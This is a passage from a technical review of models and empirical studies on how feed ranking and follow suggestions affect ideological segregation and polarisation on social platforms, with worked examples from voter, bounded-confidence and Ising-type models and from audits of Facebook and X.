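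The extra opinions don't make the groups any more separate. Every user is again connected to every other user, so Iannelli and colleagues show that disagreement can last, but they don't show that users stop encountering it.

### Recommendations from similar users

Feeds also learn about a user from other people with similar histories, a method known as collaborative filtering. Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization*, modelled users who repeatedly click on one of M items, which could stand for opinions. There is no social network, and everyone starts with the same record. The chance that user u clicks on item i when it is their turn is

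Σ_v [s_uv^α / Σ_k s_uk^α] × [r_vi^β / Σ_j r_vj^β].

Here r_vi is the number of times user v has clicked on item i, plus a small starting value. The similarity s_uv is 1 if users u and v divide their clicks among items in the same way, and close to 0 if they click on entirely different items. The first bracket is the weight the software gives to user v's history, and the second is how strongly that history favours item i. The sum includes user u's own history.

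The exponent α sets how much more the software relies on similar users than on dissimilar ones, and β sets how strongly it favours items with many clicks. Suppose a user's record has three clicks on one item and one on another. With β = 1, the software gives the first item 75% of the weight from that record, the same as its share of past clicks. That weight rises to 90% with β = 2, so an early lead grows, and falls to 63% with β = 0.5, so the lead shrinks.

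This gives a phase diagram with three regions for large populations:

| Similarity exponent (α) | Popularity exponent (β) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Below 1 | Disorder: everyone clicks on all items about equally |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | Consensus: everyone clicks on the same item |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | Polarisation: each user sticks to one item, but different groups choose different items |

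In the polarised region, users in different groups have almost no similarity, so their clicks no longer affect each other's recommendations and each group sees only its own item. If the items represent opinions, this is full segregation of what users see, and it develops from a state where no user has a preference. The half-weight voter model never reaches full segregation while both opinions survive, and the w = 0 model has it built in.

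Consensus is also stable in the polarised region, but large populations rarely reach it. When α is infinite, each user relies only on their own history and settles on an item at random. With two items and ten users, the chance that everyone settles on the same item is 1 in 512, and it halves with each additional user.

Standard collaborative filtering has α = β = 1, the point where the three regions meet. On the line β = 1, users have favourites but keep exploring other items, which is why Bellina and colleagues recommend this setting. Their model therefore predicts full segregation for software that amplifies leads more strongly than the standard formula does. The model also assumes that users follow the recommendations exactly, that they hear nothing from friends, and that their old clicks always count. Changing any of these assumptions might interrupt the process.

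Bellina and colleagues compared the model with listening records from the music site last.fm, using samples of 1,000 to 5,000 users and the 500 or 1,000 most popular artists. With β = 1, values of α between about 1.7 and 2 matched the data best, though only partially. Listeners shared many favourites and played a wide range of artists, unlike users in the model's polarised region. But the researchers chose β = 1 because the data looked consistent with it, then fitted only α, so the comparison checks consistency more than it measures how last.fm's software behaves. Music is also a weak test, since liking one band doesn't usually mean rejecting another.

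## What happens when the platform recommends whom to follow?

Account suggestions can fully segregate a platform's users, but only if people also drop old ties. In the ten-person network, suggestions alone left ρ at 0.13 because nobody dropped anyone. The models in this section therefore make each new tie replace an old one, usually on the grounds that people can keep up with only so many others. How far the camps separate depends on whom the platform suggests and, even more, on which tie people drop.

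### Friends of friends

Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) compared two ways of replacing a tie in a voter model in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*. The model has 100 people, half of them holding each opinion. At each step, a random person replaces one of their ties with probability φ and otherwise copies a random friend's opinion. With free reconnection, the new friend can be anyone who shares their opinion. With friend-of-a-friend suggestions, which imitate "people you may know" features, the new friend must share their opinion and already be a friend of one of their friends. If no such person exists, the tie stays. People may replace a tie even to someone who agrees with them, so φ here is how often ties move.

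They ran each setting 500 times on three kinds of network. With free reconnection and a high φ, the network usually split into two groups of almost equal size, one for each opinion. With friend-of-a-friend suggestions, it broke into many small groups, each with a single opinion, and left many people with no ties. When people had four ties on average, the most common group size was about 8 on networks where friends had many friends in common, and about 18 and 37 on the other two.

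The suggestion rule explains most of this. Your friends' friends always belong to the same connected component as you, so a group that breaks away never gets a suggestion that would reconnect it. Under free reconnection, a single new tie can rejoin two like-minded groups.

Ties in this model are also mutual, so when A replaces B, B loses a friend too. Someone who loses their last tie has no friends of friends and can't appear in anyone else's suggestions, so they stay isolated. On a platform like X, losing a follower doesn't reduce the number of accounts a person follows, so the isolated people are probably the least realistic part of the result.

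The sharp threshold also blurs. With free reconnection, the largest group suddenly shrinks once φ passes a critical value, much as it does without a platform. With friend-of-a-friend suggestions it shrinks gradually, because small groups and single people break off even at low φ. The two opinions also end up closer to equal in number, presumably because groups that break off early keep their opinion while the rest drift towards consensus. (The paper's conclusion states the reverse, which doesn't fit its own definition of polarisation.)

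Runs in which both opinions survive normally end in full segregation under either rule. But at φ = 1 with four ties per person, about 3% of friend-of-a-friend runs left some people tied to opponents, because they had no like-minded friend of a friend to connect to.

### What a network of 100 can show

Small networks also blur thresholds, but the transition was clear at the same size when people could reconnect freely, so the blurring here seems to come from the suggestions. The group sizes are harder to interpret. Veider and colleagues found qualitatively the same behaviour with 200 and 400 people, but they don't report whether the typical group stays at 8 people or at 8% of the population. With a million users, the typical group would have 8 people in the first case and 80,000 in the second.

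The final states at low φ are also a poor guide to what users of a large platform would experience. Below the threshold, chance brings a network of 100 people to its final state within roughly a hundred rounds, but a network of a million could stay mixed for longer than any platform has existed.

The effects of recommendations can also shrink as the number of users grows. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) found that changing when recommendations began altered the clustering of friendships by 10% among 100 users and 6% among 5,000. The simulated users have topics of interest instead of political opinions, so the comparison with ideological segregation is loose.

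### Opinions on a scale

In bounded confidence models, opinions lie on a continuous scale and, as in Axelrod's model, people who differ too much don't influence each other directly. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest version, in which two randomly chosen people move closer together if their opinions are within a fixed tolerance. People further apart can still influence each other through others. With a tolerance of 0.45, people at −0.4 and 0.4 ignore each other, but someone at 0 can draw both towards the middle.

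*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) applies this rule to 500 users who each follow about 15 accounts. Opinions start evenly spread between −1 and 1. At every step, a user reads posts from followed accounts plus ten recommended posts, and their opinion moves a fraction α of the way towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of it. With probability q, they also unfollow someone whose post fell outside that range and follow the author of a recommended post inside it.

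Suppose a user at 0.2 sees posts at 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6. They ignore the last one, and the other two average 0.45. With α = 0.1, the user moves to 0.225. They may then unfollow the author at −0.6 and follow someone whose opinion is closer to their own.

One recommender picks the posts closest to the user's opinion. The other picks recent posts by accounts that have the most neighbours in common with the user, regardless of opinion. Users can follow the accounts whose posts they are shown, so both recommenders change the network as well as the feed.

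### Which divides first, the ties or the opinions?

Zhao and colleagues measure segregation and polarisation separately. Their segregation index is based on the share of follow ties between people whose opinions are within 0.45 of each other. About 40% of ties meet this condition by chance at the start, so they set the index to 0 at that level and 1 at 100%. A share of 70% gives an index of about 0.5. Their polarisation index compares the distances between all pairs of opinions, whether or not the two people are tied, with those in a random population (0) and a fully clustered one (1).

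Plotting the first index against the second shows whether ties segregate before opinions divide. For a run that ends in two camps, the area under the curve is near 1 if ties segregate first, near 0 if opinions divide first, and about 0.5 if both happen together. Zhao and colleagues class a run as segregation-first if the area is at least 0.6.

Whether opinions divide before users rearrange their ties depends heavily on how quickly opinions change relative to ties. In two example runs with random recommendations and q = 0.025, opinions divided first when α was 0.05. When α was 0.005, opinions changed so slowly that users had time to rearrange their ties first.

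When α and q were about equal, recommending users by opinion made segregation more likely to come before polarisation, while recommending them by network position more often led to polarisation first. The paper's title states this result, but it holds for only part of the range tested. In some runs where influence was much stronger than rewiring, recommending by opinion had the opposite effect. Nobody has measured α and q on a platform in a way that would show which case applies.

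Many runs ended in consensus. The segregation index is 1 there too, since everyone follows people who agree with them, just as ρ = 0 can mean consensus in a spin model. Most of these populations polarised first, some almost completely. Recommending by opinion reduced this temporary polarisation. A recommender that shows people only similar views can therefore help them reach consensus with less polarisation along the way, at least when opinions start evenly spread and each person's range overlaps with others'.

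Zhao and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.45 because the model tends to form two camps at around 0.4 and they wanted some runs to reach consensus as well. The mixture of outcomes results partly from that choice.

### What reposts do

Users in this model can also repost something they agree with instead of writing their own post. Runs classed as segregation-first almost always ended in consensus when reposting was not allowed, so the label doesn't mean that opinions stayed divided. A substantial share of these runs ended in two or more lasting camps once users could repost.

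Reposts carry posts beyond the author's followers, so they can expose users to unwelcome views from accounts they otherwise agree with. For example, a user at 0 might follow someone at 0.3 who reposts a view at 0.7, which is close enough for the reposter but too far for the user. In segregation-first runs, reposting raised the number of unfollow-and-replace events by 34%, and these events continued later into the run. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reposts also trap slow-moving users in local clusters before the whole population can converge.

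### Suggestions that ignore opinions

A platform can separate people by opinion without knowing their opinions. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, found that linking people who share many neighbours creates well-defined communities, which make it easier for opinions to polarise. They also found that linking people who share few neighbours made opinions more moderate in simulated populations where contact with the other side draws some people closer and pushes others away.

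*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) extends this model to mix suggestions based on shared friends with suggestions based on similar opinions. Users accept every suggestion and drop a random existing tie. An exponent controls how strongly the software favours similarity. At an exponent of 1, a candidate with six shared friends is about three times as likely to be suggested as one with two. At an exponent of 3, the same candidate is about 27 times as likely.

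After each round of suggestions, a user's opinion x becomes

0.99x + 0.1 × (average of tanh(0.3 × friend's opinion)).

Opinions can range from −10 to 10. In a group where everyone agrees, the shared opinion x settles where x = 10 tanh(0.3x). With m = x/10, this becomes m = tanh(3m), the mean-field Ising equation with βJz = 3. The solution is m = 0.995, so a group cut off from the rest becomes almost as extreme as the scale allows. A connected network with random suggestions reaches agreement, so any lasting division in this model comes from the recommender.

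When suggestions relied mainly on opinions, the network split into two separate camps of about equal size once the exponent passed roughly 1. When they relied mainly on shared friends, the network split only at a higher exponent, into one tightly connected majority with many small opposing groups around it. Veider and colleagues found a similar pattern with friend-of-a-friend suggestions, although the influence rule is different.

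When the software strongly favoured recommending people with similar opinions, adding a weak preference for people with shared friends (an exponent below 1) kept both opinions in one connected network and made them less extreme.

### Real recommenders and different starting points

*The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2022) simulated several real recommendation methods on networks of 400 people with about 5,500 follow ties. One method compares users' neighbours. Another, personalised PageRank, follows random paths through the network that keep returning to the user, and suggests the accounts it reaches most often. A third, SALSA, was part of Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature. The study also tested an idealised recommender that matches people by opinion.

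The starting networks varied in how separate their communities were and how far people agreed with their own community. Every recommender strengthened echo chambers when most people shared their community's opinion but many ties still crossed between communities. If the communities were already well separated, the recommenders usually made little difference, and PageRank and SALSA sometimes mixed people together. If people disagreed within their communities, the recommenders generally had little effect on echo chambers or weakened them slightly.

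The measure of echo chambers here is the correlation between a person's opinion and the average opinion of those they follow. The table shows how much this correlation changed with PageRank recommendations under a bounded confidence rule, compared with runs with no recommender.

| Starting network | Random tie dropped | Ties to distant opinions dropped more often |
|---|---|---|
| Little agreement within communities, many ties between them | −0.03 | +0.64 |
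| Little agreement within communities, few ties between them | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Much agreement within communities, many ties between them | +0.08 | +0.76 |
| Much agreement within communities, few ties between them | 0.00 | +0.08 |

The first column supports the claim that recommenders amplify existing agreement, but even the largest increase is modest. The values in the second column are much larger. Simulated users unfollow someone only when they accept a suggestion, so the comparison runs have no unfollowing. Most of the second column therefore probably reflects selective unfollowing more than PageRank itself.

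Whether people within a community must agree at the start also depends on the measure. A second index, based on how rarely random paths cross between the two sides, rose by 0.13 with PageRank in both networks with many ties between communities, regardless of how much people within each community initially agreed.

Cinus and colleagues limited the number of recommendations to keep the network connected, so they could not have found a complete split. Within that limit, replacing a small share of PageRank's suggestions with accounts that held different opinions reversed PageRank's effect on both measures.

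### Which assumption produces the complete split?

The models differ in whom the software suggests, when users accept and which tie they drop.

| Model | Whom the software suggests | When users accept | Tie dropped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veider and colleagues | Like-minded friends of friends | Always | Any | Many small single-opinion groups |
| Zhao and colleagues | Authors with similar opinions or shared neighbours | With probability q, if the post is agreeable | One that disagrees | Consensus or separate camps |
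| Dantas Franco and colleagues | People with similar opinions or shared friends | Always | Random | Consensus, connected camps or separate groups |
| Cinus and colleagues | Accounts picked by real methods | More often for stronger suggestions | Random in the main runs | Connected by design |

Of these assumptions, the one about which ties people drop matters most, as a simple count shows. Suppose opinions stay fixed, and let ρ be the share of existing ties that cross between camps and k the share of new ties that do. If people drop ties at random, each replacement removes a cross-camp tie with probability ρ and adds one with probability k. ρ therefore drifts towards k, and the network splits completely only if k is zero. If people drop only ties to opponents, each replacement removes one cross-camp tie and adds one with probability k, so ρ falls to zero for any k below 1.

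Take a network with 10,000 ties, of which 2,000 are unlike:

| Tie dropped | No new ties cross (k = 0) | Half of new ties cross (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | ρ = 0 after about 82,000 replacements | ρ rises from 0.2 to about 0.5 |
| Only opponents | ρ = 0 after 2,000 replacements | ρ = 0 after about 4,000 replacements |

Selective unfollowing can thus separate the camps even when suggestions ignore opinion. If people drop ties at random, the camps separate only when suggestions are perfectly biased. Acceptance matters mainly through k, since users who reject opponents reduce the share of new ties that link the two camps. If people also change their minds, ties between opponents keep appearing, so the rate at which ties are replaced matters again.

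The same count helps explain why recommendations based on shared friends can either mix the camps or divide them. With two equal camps, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a friend of a friend is in the other camp with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ). This is 0.32 when ρ = 0.2, so picking friends of friends at random would bring the camps closer together. But people in the same camp share more friends, and raising the number of shared friends to an exponent of 2 lowers k to about 0.18, just below ρ, while an exponent of 3 lowers it to about 0.09. The camps then separate further with each replacement. In a simplified version with fixed groups, Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues likewise found that ties between groups disappeared once the exponent exceeded 1.

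In small simulations, nearly complete segregation can look complete. If one tie in a thousand crosses ideological lines, a network of 100 people with four ties each has 0.2 such ties on average, so it will usually appear fully split. A network of a million people with four ties each would have about 2,000. How often users accept suggestions and whom they unfollow have to be measured. One source of data is an experiment on X, covered in a later section, that recorded which accounts people followed after their feed changed.

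## Does ranking for engagement mean showing people what they agree with?

Ranking for engagement only partly means showing people what they agree with. Most of the models so far assume a feed that favours agreement, but a platform ranks posts by the engagement it predicts, and people also engage with posts that make them angry. Audits of Twitter, now X, suggest that its ranking favours partisan and hostile posts, some of which come from the reader's opponents.

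### Likes, shares and replies

Ranking for engagement means showing people what they agree with when the platform counts actions that people reserve for content from their own side. Sharing seems to be one such action. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) cites research on Facebook by Braghieri and colleagues, in which liberals shared left-leaning articles about three times as often as moderate ones and almost never shared right-leaning ones, while conservatives did the reverse.

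Replies and viewing time are more ambiguous signs of agreement, since people also reply to argue and keep watching in disbelief. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, cite an audit of TikTok in which watching at least a quarter of a video significantly changed later recommendations, though people may watch that much without approving of the video.

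Suppose a feed has room for two of the four posts below. The likes and replies per 100 views are made up, and the last three columns give each post's score under different weights.

| Post | Likes | Replies | Only likes count | A reply counts as three likes | The same, with a penalty for "not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the reader, calm | 10 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Agrees, attacks the other side | 12 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
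| Disagrees, calm | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Disagrees, attacks the reader's side | 1 | 8 | 1 | 25 | 9 |

If only likes count, both places go to posts that agree with the reader. If a reply counts as three likes, the attack on the reader's side comes first, and half the feed crosses between the camps. (It makes the top two as soon as a reply is worth more than about 1.3 likes.)

The last column subtracts 79 likes for each tap on "not interested", roughly the ratio in Mick's reading of X's code. If only two readers in a thousand tap it for the hostile opposing post, that post loses about 16 points and drops out of the feed. The calm post from the other side never appears there, though it may be the most likely to change the reader's mind.

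### When engagement is defined as agreement

Some models with an explicit engagement objective assume from the start that people prefer content they agree with. For example, *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users are more satisfied the closer content is to their own opinion. Users' opinions move towards a weighted average of the content they consume, their friends' opinions and their own starting opinion, while creators drift towards their audience. In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, users formed distinct clusters around creators when the feed offered each user the five closest creators.

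The researchers then aimed the feed at the average opinion of everyone within d steps of the user in the influence network. With d = 3, the clusters became much weaker while satisfaction stayed high. With d = 6, satisfaction fell a lot. So even if people engage only with what they agree with, a platform may be able to avoid most of the clustering by giving up a little engagement.

De Pasquale and colleagues also make engagement depend on agreement in their example, where the feed shows each user content from the nearer end of a scale from 0 to 1. They assume engagement is proportional to x × r, the user's opinion times the stance of the content. Mixing in random content, which reduces polarisation in their model, therefore also reduces engagement.

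As written, however, this product doesn't reward agreement. For a user at 0.3, content at 0 scores 0 and content at 1 scores 0.3, so a feed that maximised the product would show everybody content at 1. Two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 would reach about 0.83 and 0.82 after ten items, compared with 0.83 and 0.17 when the feed matches their side. On a scale from −1 to 1, the product does reward matching sides and the users split as intended, so a small change in how the model defines engagement can turn polarisation into consensus.

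### When popularity counts as well

Davidson and Ye model an endless video feed, with opinions and videos placed between −1 and 1. The software gives each video a score for each user:

score = (1 − ω) × (user's like rate + watch score)/2 + ω × (video's share of everyone's recent likes).

The software recommends a video with probability proportional to e^(α × score), where α is how strictly it follows the score. The parameter ω is the weight on popularity. Dislikes don't count, so anger can't promote a video.

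Users tend to like videos close to their own opinion. They watch longer when a video is on their side, and longer still when it is extreme. Someone at 0.5 watches 92% of a video at 1, 78% of one at 0.5 and 8% of one at −1. If w is the fraction watched, the user's next opinion is

0.9 × [w × video's stance + (1 − w) × current opinion] + 0.1 × starting opinion.

The video at 1 moves a user who also started at 0.5 to about 0.92, while the one at −1 moves them only to about 0.40. The video that holds their attention longest expresses a more extreme version of their own view.

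Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users for 1,000 rounds, starting from either mostly neutral or already divided opinions. The table shows how polarisation changed.

| Stances available | Popularity weight (ω) | Strictness (α) | Neutral start | Divided start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (both extreme) | 0.5 | 7 | Much higher | Much higher |
| 3 to 9 | 0.5 | 7 | Lower | Lower |
| 21 | 0.5 | 7 | Little change | Slightly lower |
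| 21 | 0.5 | Above 16 | Higher by about a third | Lower |
| 11 | Below 0.5 | 7 | Higher | Slightly higher |
| 11 | Above 0.5 | 7 | Lower | Lower |

Polarisation falls when one video goes viral and opinions gather around it. That video is usually neutral or close to it, because moderate content is near enough to most people's opinions for them to like it. But the model measures popularity across all users, so two camps can't each have their own viral video. Davidson and Ye acknowledge this limitation, which probably makes the model underestimate polarisation in divided populations.

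Even with only two extreme videos, the feed isn't fully segregated. If both are equally popular, a user at one end still gets the opposite video about 3% of the time, because the selection rule gives every video some chance of being shown.

In the model by Germano and colleagues, all users see the same ranking of news items. Each click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and each "highlight", such as a like or share, adds a further η. Most users prefer to click on items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. Users highlight only items close to their own view, and users with extreme views highlight more often. In the simplest version of the formula, a user half a standard deviation from the centre has a 12% chance of being someone who highlights, compared with 86% for a user two standard deviations away.

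Raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average gap between what the two sides clicked on from 1.8 to 2.8. The ranking amplifies the choices of the most active users, who are also the most extreme. When Germano and colleagues made everyone equally likely to highlight, the same change reduced the gap from 1.8 to 1.3, because most users are near the centre and their highlights now decided the ranking. Giving each side its own ranking widened the gap in both cases, but it isn't necessary for polarisation here. The gap can grow while both sides see an identical list, with no segregation of shown posts at all. (It measures what people read, as the model doesn't track how their opinions change.)

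In January 2018 Facebook gave shares and reactions more weight relative to clicks, which corresponds to raising η. Germano and colleagues compared surveys of 26,558 Italians from before and after. People who used the internet to form political opinions became about five percentage points more likely than others to describe their position as something other than moderate, a description that 36% of respondents chose before the change. American surveys showed a change in the same direction. But the Italian survey had no questions about Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018, which might have affected internet users differently from other voters.

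### What Twitter's ranking selected

The most direct evidence on the first link in the hypothesis comes from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), a study of 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without first seeing them in their feed.

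The table gives differences between the engagement ranking and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological ratings.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
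| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed. This suggests that the feed doesn't simply give people the politics they want.

A hostile tweet doesn't always expose readers to the other side, though, because it may come from their own. To see what users would choose, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The resulting top ten tweets were less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking's top ten, but mostly because fewer of them came from the other side. Attacks on the reader's side became rarer, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about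 as common.

So on Twitter, ranking by what people said they wanted would have segregated the posts they saw more than ranking by engagement did. This might not hold with a larger pool of tweets, since the algorithm had picked about half of this small one for engagement, and civil posts from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

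The study covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influences the chronological baseline, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

### Audits with automated accounts

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used artificial users instead in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election in November 2024, and a language model played one of 14 American personas on each account. The accounts browsed both the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Toxic posts, political posts and posts that set social groups against each other were more common in "For You" than in "Following".

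"For You" showed more right-leaning content to both left-leaning and right-leaning personas, and less left-leaning content to right-leaning ones. Right-leaning personas therefore got a feed closer to their own views, while left-leaning personas got more posts they would disagree with. In the voter model, a feed that favours one side in this way leads towards consensus rather than segregation.

The comparison doesn't isolate ranking, because "For You" also includes posts from strangers. The accounts could like posts, follow authors and read replies, but couldn't write angry replies. If such replies lead a feed to show a user more hostile opponents, Morosini and colleagues would have missed part of the effect.

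*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that other audits of the platform also found a tilt to the right. In one of them, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 automated accounts during the 2024 election and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure among people who didn't follow them. In an earlier audit, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) found that Twitter's algorithm showed more niche partisan accounts and fewer sources popular with both parties.

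Agreement may matter more on Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues, cited by Germano and colleagues, attribute 82% of the polarisation in news consumption there to what the feed shows people. But a feed also reflects whom people befriend and follow, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of ranking alone. Similarly, Milli and colleagues note that YouTube viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

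### What hostile posts do in an Ising-type model

A feed full of hostile opponents can make readers more or less likely to leave their camp, depending on how they respond to the posts. In the touching camps of the ten-person network, A has three friends who agree with A and one, F, who doesn't. The table gives A's chance of switching opinion in one update under Glauber's rule, with βJ = 0.5. If F's posts repel A, the coupling between A and F becomes negative.

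| Effect of F's posts on A | Feed hides F | F shown as often as each other friend | F shown three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attract | 4.7% | 12% | 50% |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Repel | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

If users still move towards the views in hostile posts from the other camp, ranking those posts higher protects the minority. In the earlier voter example, where 20% held opinion A, giving opposing posts half weight made that share shrink. Giving them double weight raises it to 29%, 37% and 42% over three rounds, and then towards an even split, where two thirds of the posts users see come from the other camp.

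If hostile posts have no effect, A behaves as if the feed had hidden F. A researcher who counted posts would find a mixed feed, even though neither camp influenced the other.

If posts from the opposing side repel users, showing more of them makes both camps more stable, as hostile ties do in social balance models. A later section covers the data on which response to these posts is most common.

In all three cases, the hostile posts keep the feed from being fully segregated. Readers may still unfollow opponents whose posts make them angry, which can completely separate the camps in the follow network. A feed that puts opponents' angriest posts first could speed up this separation, but some of the hostile posts on X come from accounts the reader doesn't follow and so can't unfollow.

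## How segregated are users on real platforms?

On Facebook, which has supplied the most detailed data, roughly one in five friendships is between a liberal and a conservative. With random mixing the share would be about half, and with full segregation it would be zero. More recent data suggest that users are also separating by moving to different platforms, which can easily be missed when studying a single platform.

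### Translating the measures into ρ

Few studies report ρ, the share of ties that cross between camps, but several common measures are related to it. One is Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's isolation index, which is the average conservative share of the audience at outlets conservatives visit, minus the same average for outlets liberals visit. As Solomon Messing explains in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), the index runs from 0, when both sides visit the same outlet, to 1, when the two sides have no outlets in common.

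Suppose there are equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and only two news sites. Conservatives make 80% of their visits to the first site, and liberals make 80% of theirs to the second. The average conservative visit goes to a site with a 68% conservative audience, and the average liberal visit to one with a 32% conservative audience, so the index is 0.36. Two random visitors to the same site disagree 32% of the time. If we call that chance ρ, the index is 1 − 2ρ. (For camps of unequal size, divide ρ by its value under random mixing and subtract the result from 1.)

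Another measure is modularity, which *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) defines as

Q = (1/2L) Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j/2L) δ_ij,

with the symbols slightly changed here. The sum runs over all pairs of people. L is the number of ties, A_ij is 1 if i and j have a tie, k_i is the number of ties i has, and δ_ij is 1 if both belong to the same group. Q is therefore the share of ties inside groups, minus the share that would fall there if people kept their number of ties but chose partners at random. When the groups are two equal camps, Q = 0.5 − ρ.

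| Measure | Random mixing | Touching camps from the ten-person network | Full segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cross-camp ties (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Isolation index | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Modularity | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Researchers often calculate modularity for communities that software has found using only the ties between users. A high value then shows that the network has clusters, but users in the same cluster may still disagree with each other.

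Audience overlap is the share of reading, or of readers, that two groups have in common. In the two-site example, the camps' reading overlaps by 40%. An overlap of zero means an isolation index of 1. But two people who read the same article don't necessarily influence each other, so these audience measures are better at describing what people see than who is connected to whom.

### Facebook friendships in 2014

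Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. Counting only friends who also stated their politics, 20% of the median liberal's friends were conservative, and 18% of the median conservative's friends were liberal.

If we treat the medians as averages and assume the two camps are about equal in size, these figures give a ρ of 0.19. But the friends include moderates, whom a two-valued spin cannot represent. If moderates make up a fifth of friends, removing them raises the shares to 25% and 22.5% and ρ to about 0.24. The isolation index would then be 0.52 and the modularity 0.26. On these assumptions, Facebook's users were slightly less segregated than the touching camps.

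Some users had far fewer friends on the other side. For a quarter of liberals and a quarter of conservatives, the share was 9% or less. But a user at 9% with 200 friends who state their politics would still have 18 on the other side.

### How much did Facebook's ranking add?

Bakshy and colleagues also followed news stories from posting to reading between July 2014 and January 2015. They classed each story as liberal or conservative by the politics of the Facebook users who shared it. The table shows the proportion of stories from the other side. The last two rows are rough calculations from their estimates of how much ranking and clicking reduced that proportion.

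| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Stories shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Stories shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Stories shown in the feed | About 22% | About 34% |
| Stories clicked on | About 21% | About 30% |

For liberals, their mix of friends made by far the largest difference. Ranking made a story from the other side 8% less likely to appear than a like-minded one, and liberals were a further 6% less likely to click on it. For conservatives, the figures were 5% for ranking and 17% for clicking.

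Bakshy and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than ranking did. For liberals, ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking, so the conclusion holds only if choosing friends is counted among those choices. Messing, a co-author, later accepted the criticism that this conclusion overlooked the influence of Facebook's friend suggestions on whom people befriend.

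González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the analysis for 208 million American users around the 2020 election, including posts from pages and groups as well as friends. Segregation was high in what users could have seen, higher in what the feed showed them, and highest in what they engaged with. They also found a substantial amount of news that only conservatives consumed, with no liberal equivalent.

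Messing disputed the second step in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). Ranking increased segregation when the researchers grouped stories by website, but made no meaningful difference overall when they treated each story separately. Grouping by website works poorly for sites like YouTube, which host material from both sides. González-Bailón and Lazer pointed out in their reply that ranking increased segregation in posts from users and pages. It greatly reduced segregation in posts from groups, which explains how the total could stay about the same. They also noted that the distribution of stories' audiences became more polarised after ranking, even when they analysed individual stories.

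Messing seems right about the overall effect on segregation, but an average effect of zero can include opposing effects that matter in a model. If people trust friends more than strangers in a group, more segregation among friends' posts could outweigh less segregation among group posts. Neither side's figures include the effect of friend, page and group suggestions, which help determine which posts the feed can rank.

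### Measuring the slant of each article

Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, trained a language model to rate the political slant of about a million articles published in 2019. They compared the average slant of articles that registered Democrats and Republicans saw, clicked and shared on Facebook. On a scale where 1 means each party sees only the most extreme articles on its own side, the gap was 0.13 for articles in the feed, 0.16 for clicks and 0.23 for shares.

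Most of the gap in clicks was therefore already in the feed, but much of that could come from what friends share rather than from ranking. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that if users saw only what their friends shared, the gap in what they saw would still be at least 60% of its actual size. That leaves at most 40% for ranking, followed pages, groups and everything else combined. The estimate is rough, partly because it combines sharing data from 2019 with friendship data from the 2015 study.

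A gap of 0.16 is 89% of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average *Fox News* article. It can't be converted to ρ, because segregation can be complete even when the gap in slant is zero. Braghieri and colleagues give the example of a country where Democrats and Republicans live in different places and read only neutral local news, so nobody reads the same article as anyone in the other party.

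### Platforms with and without an adjustable feed

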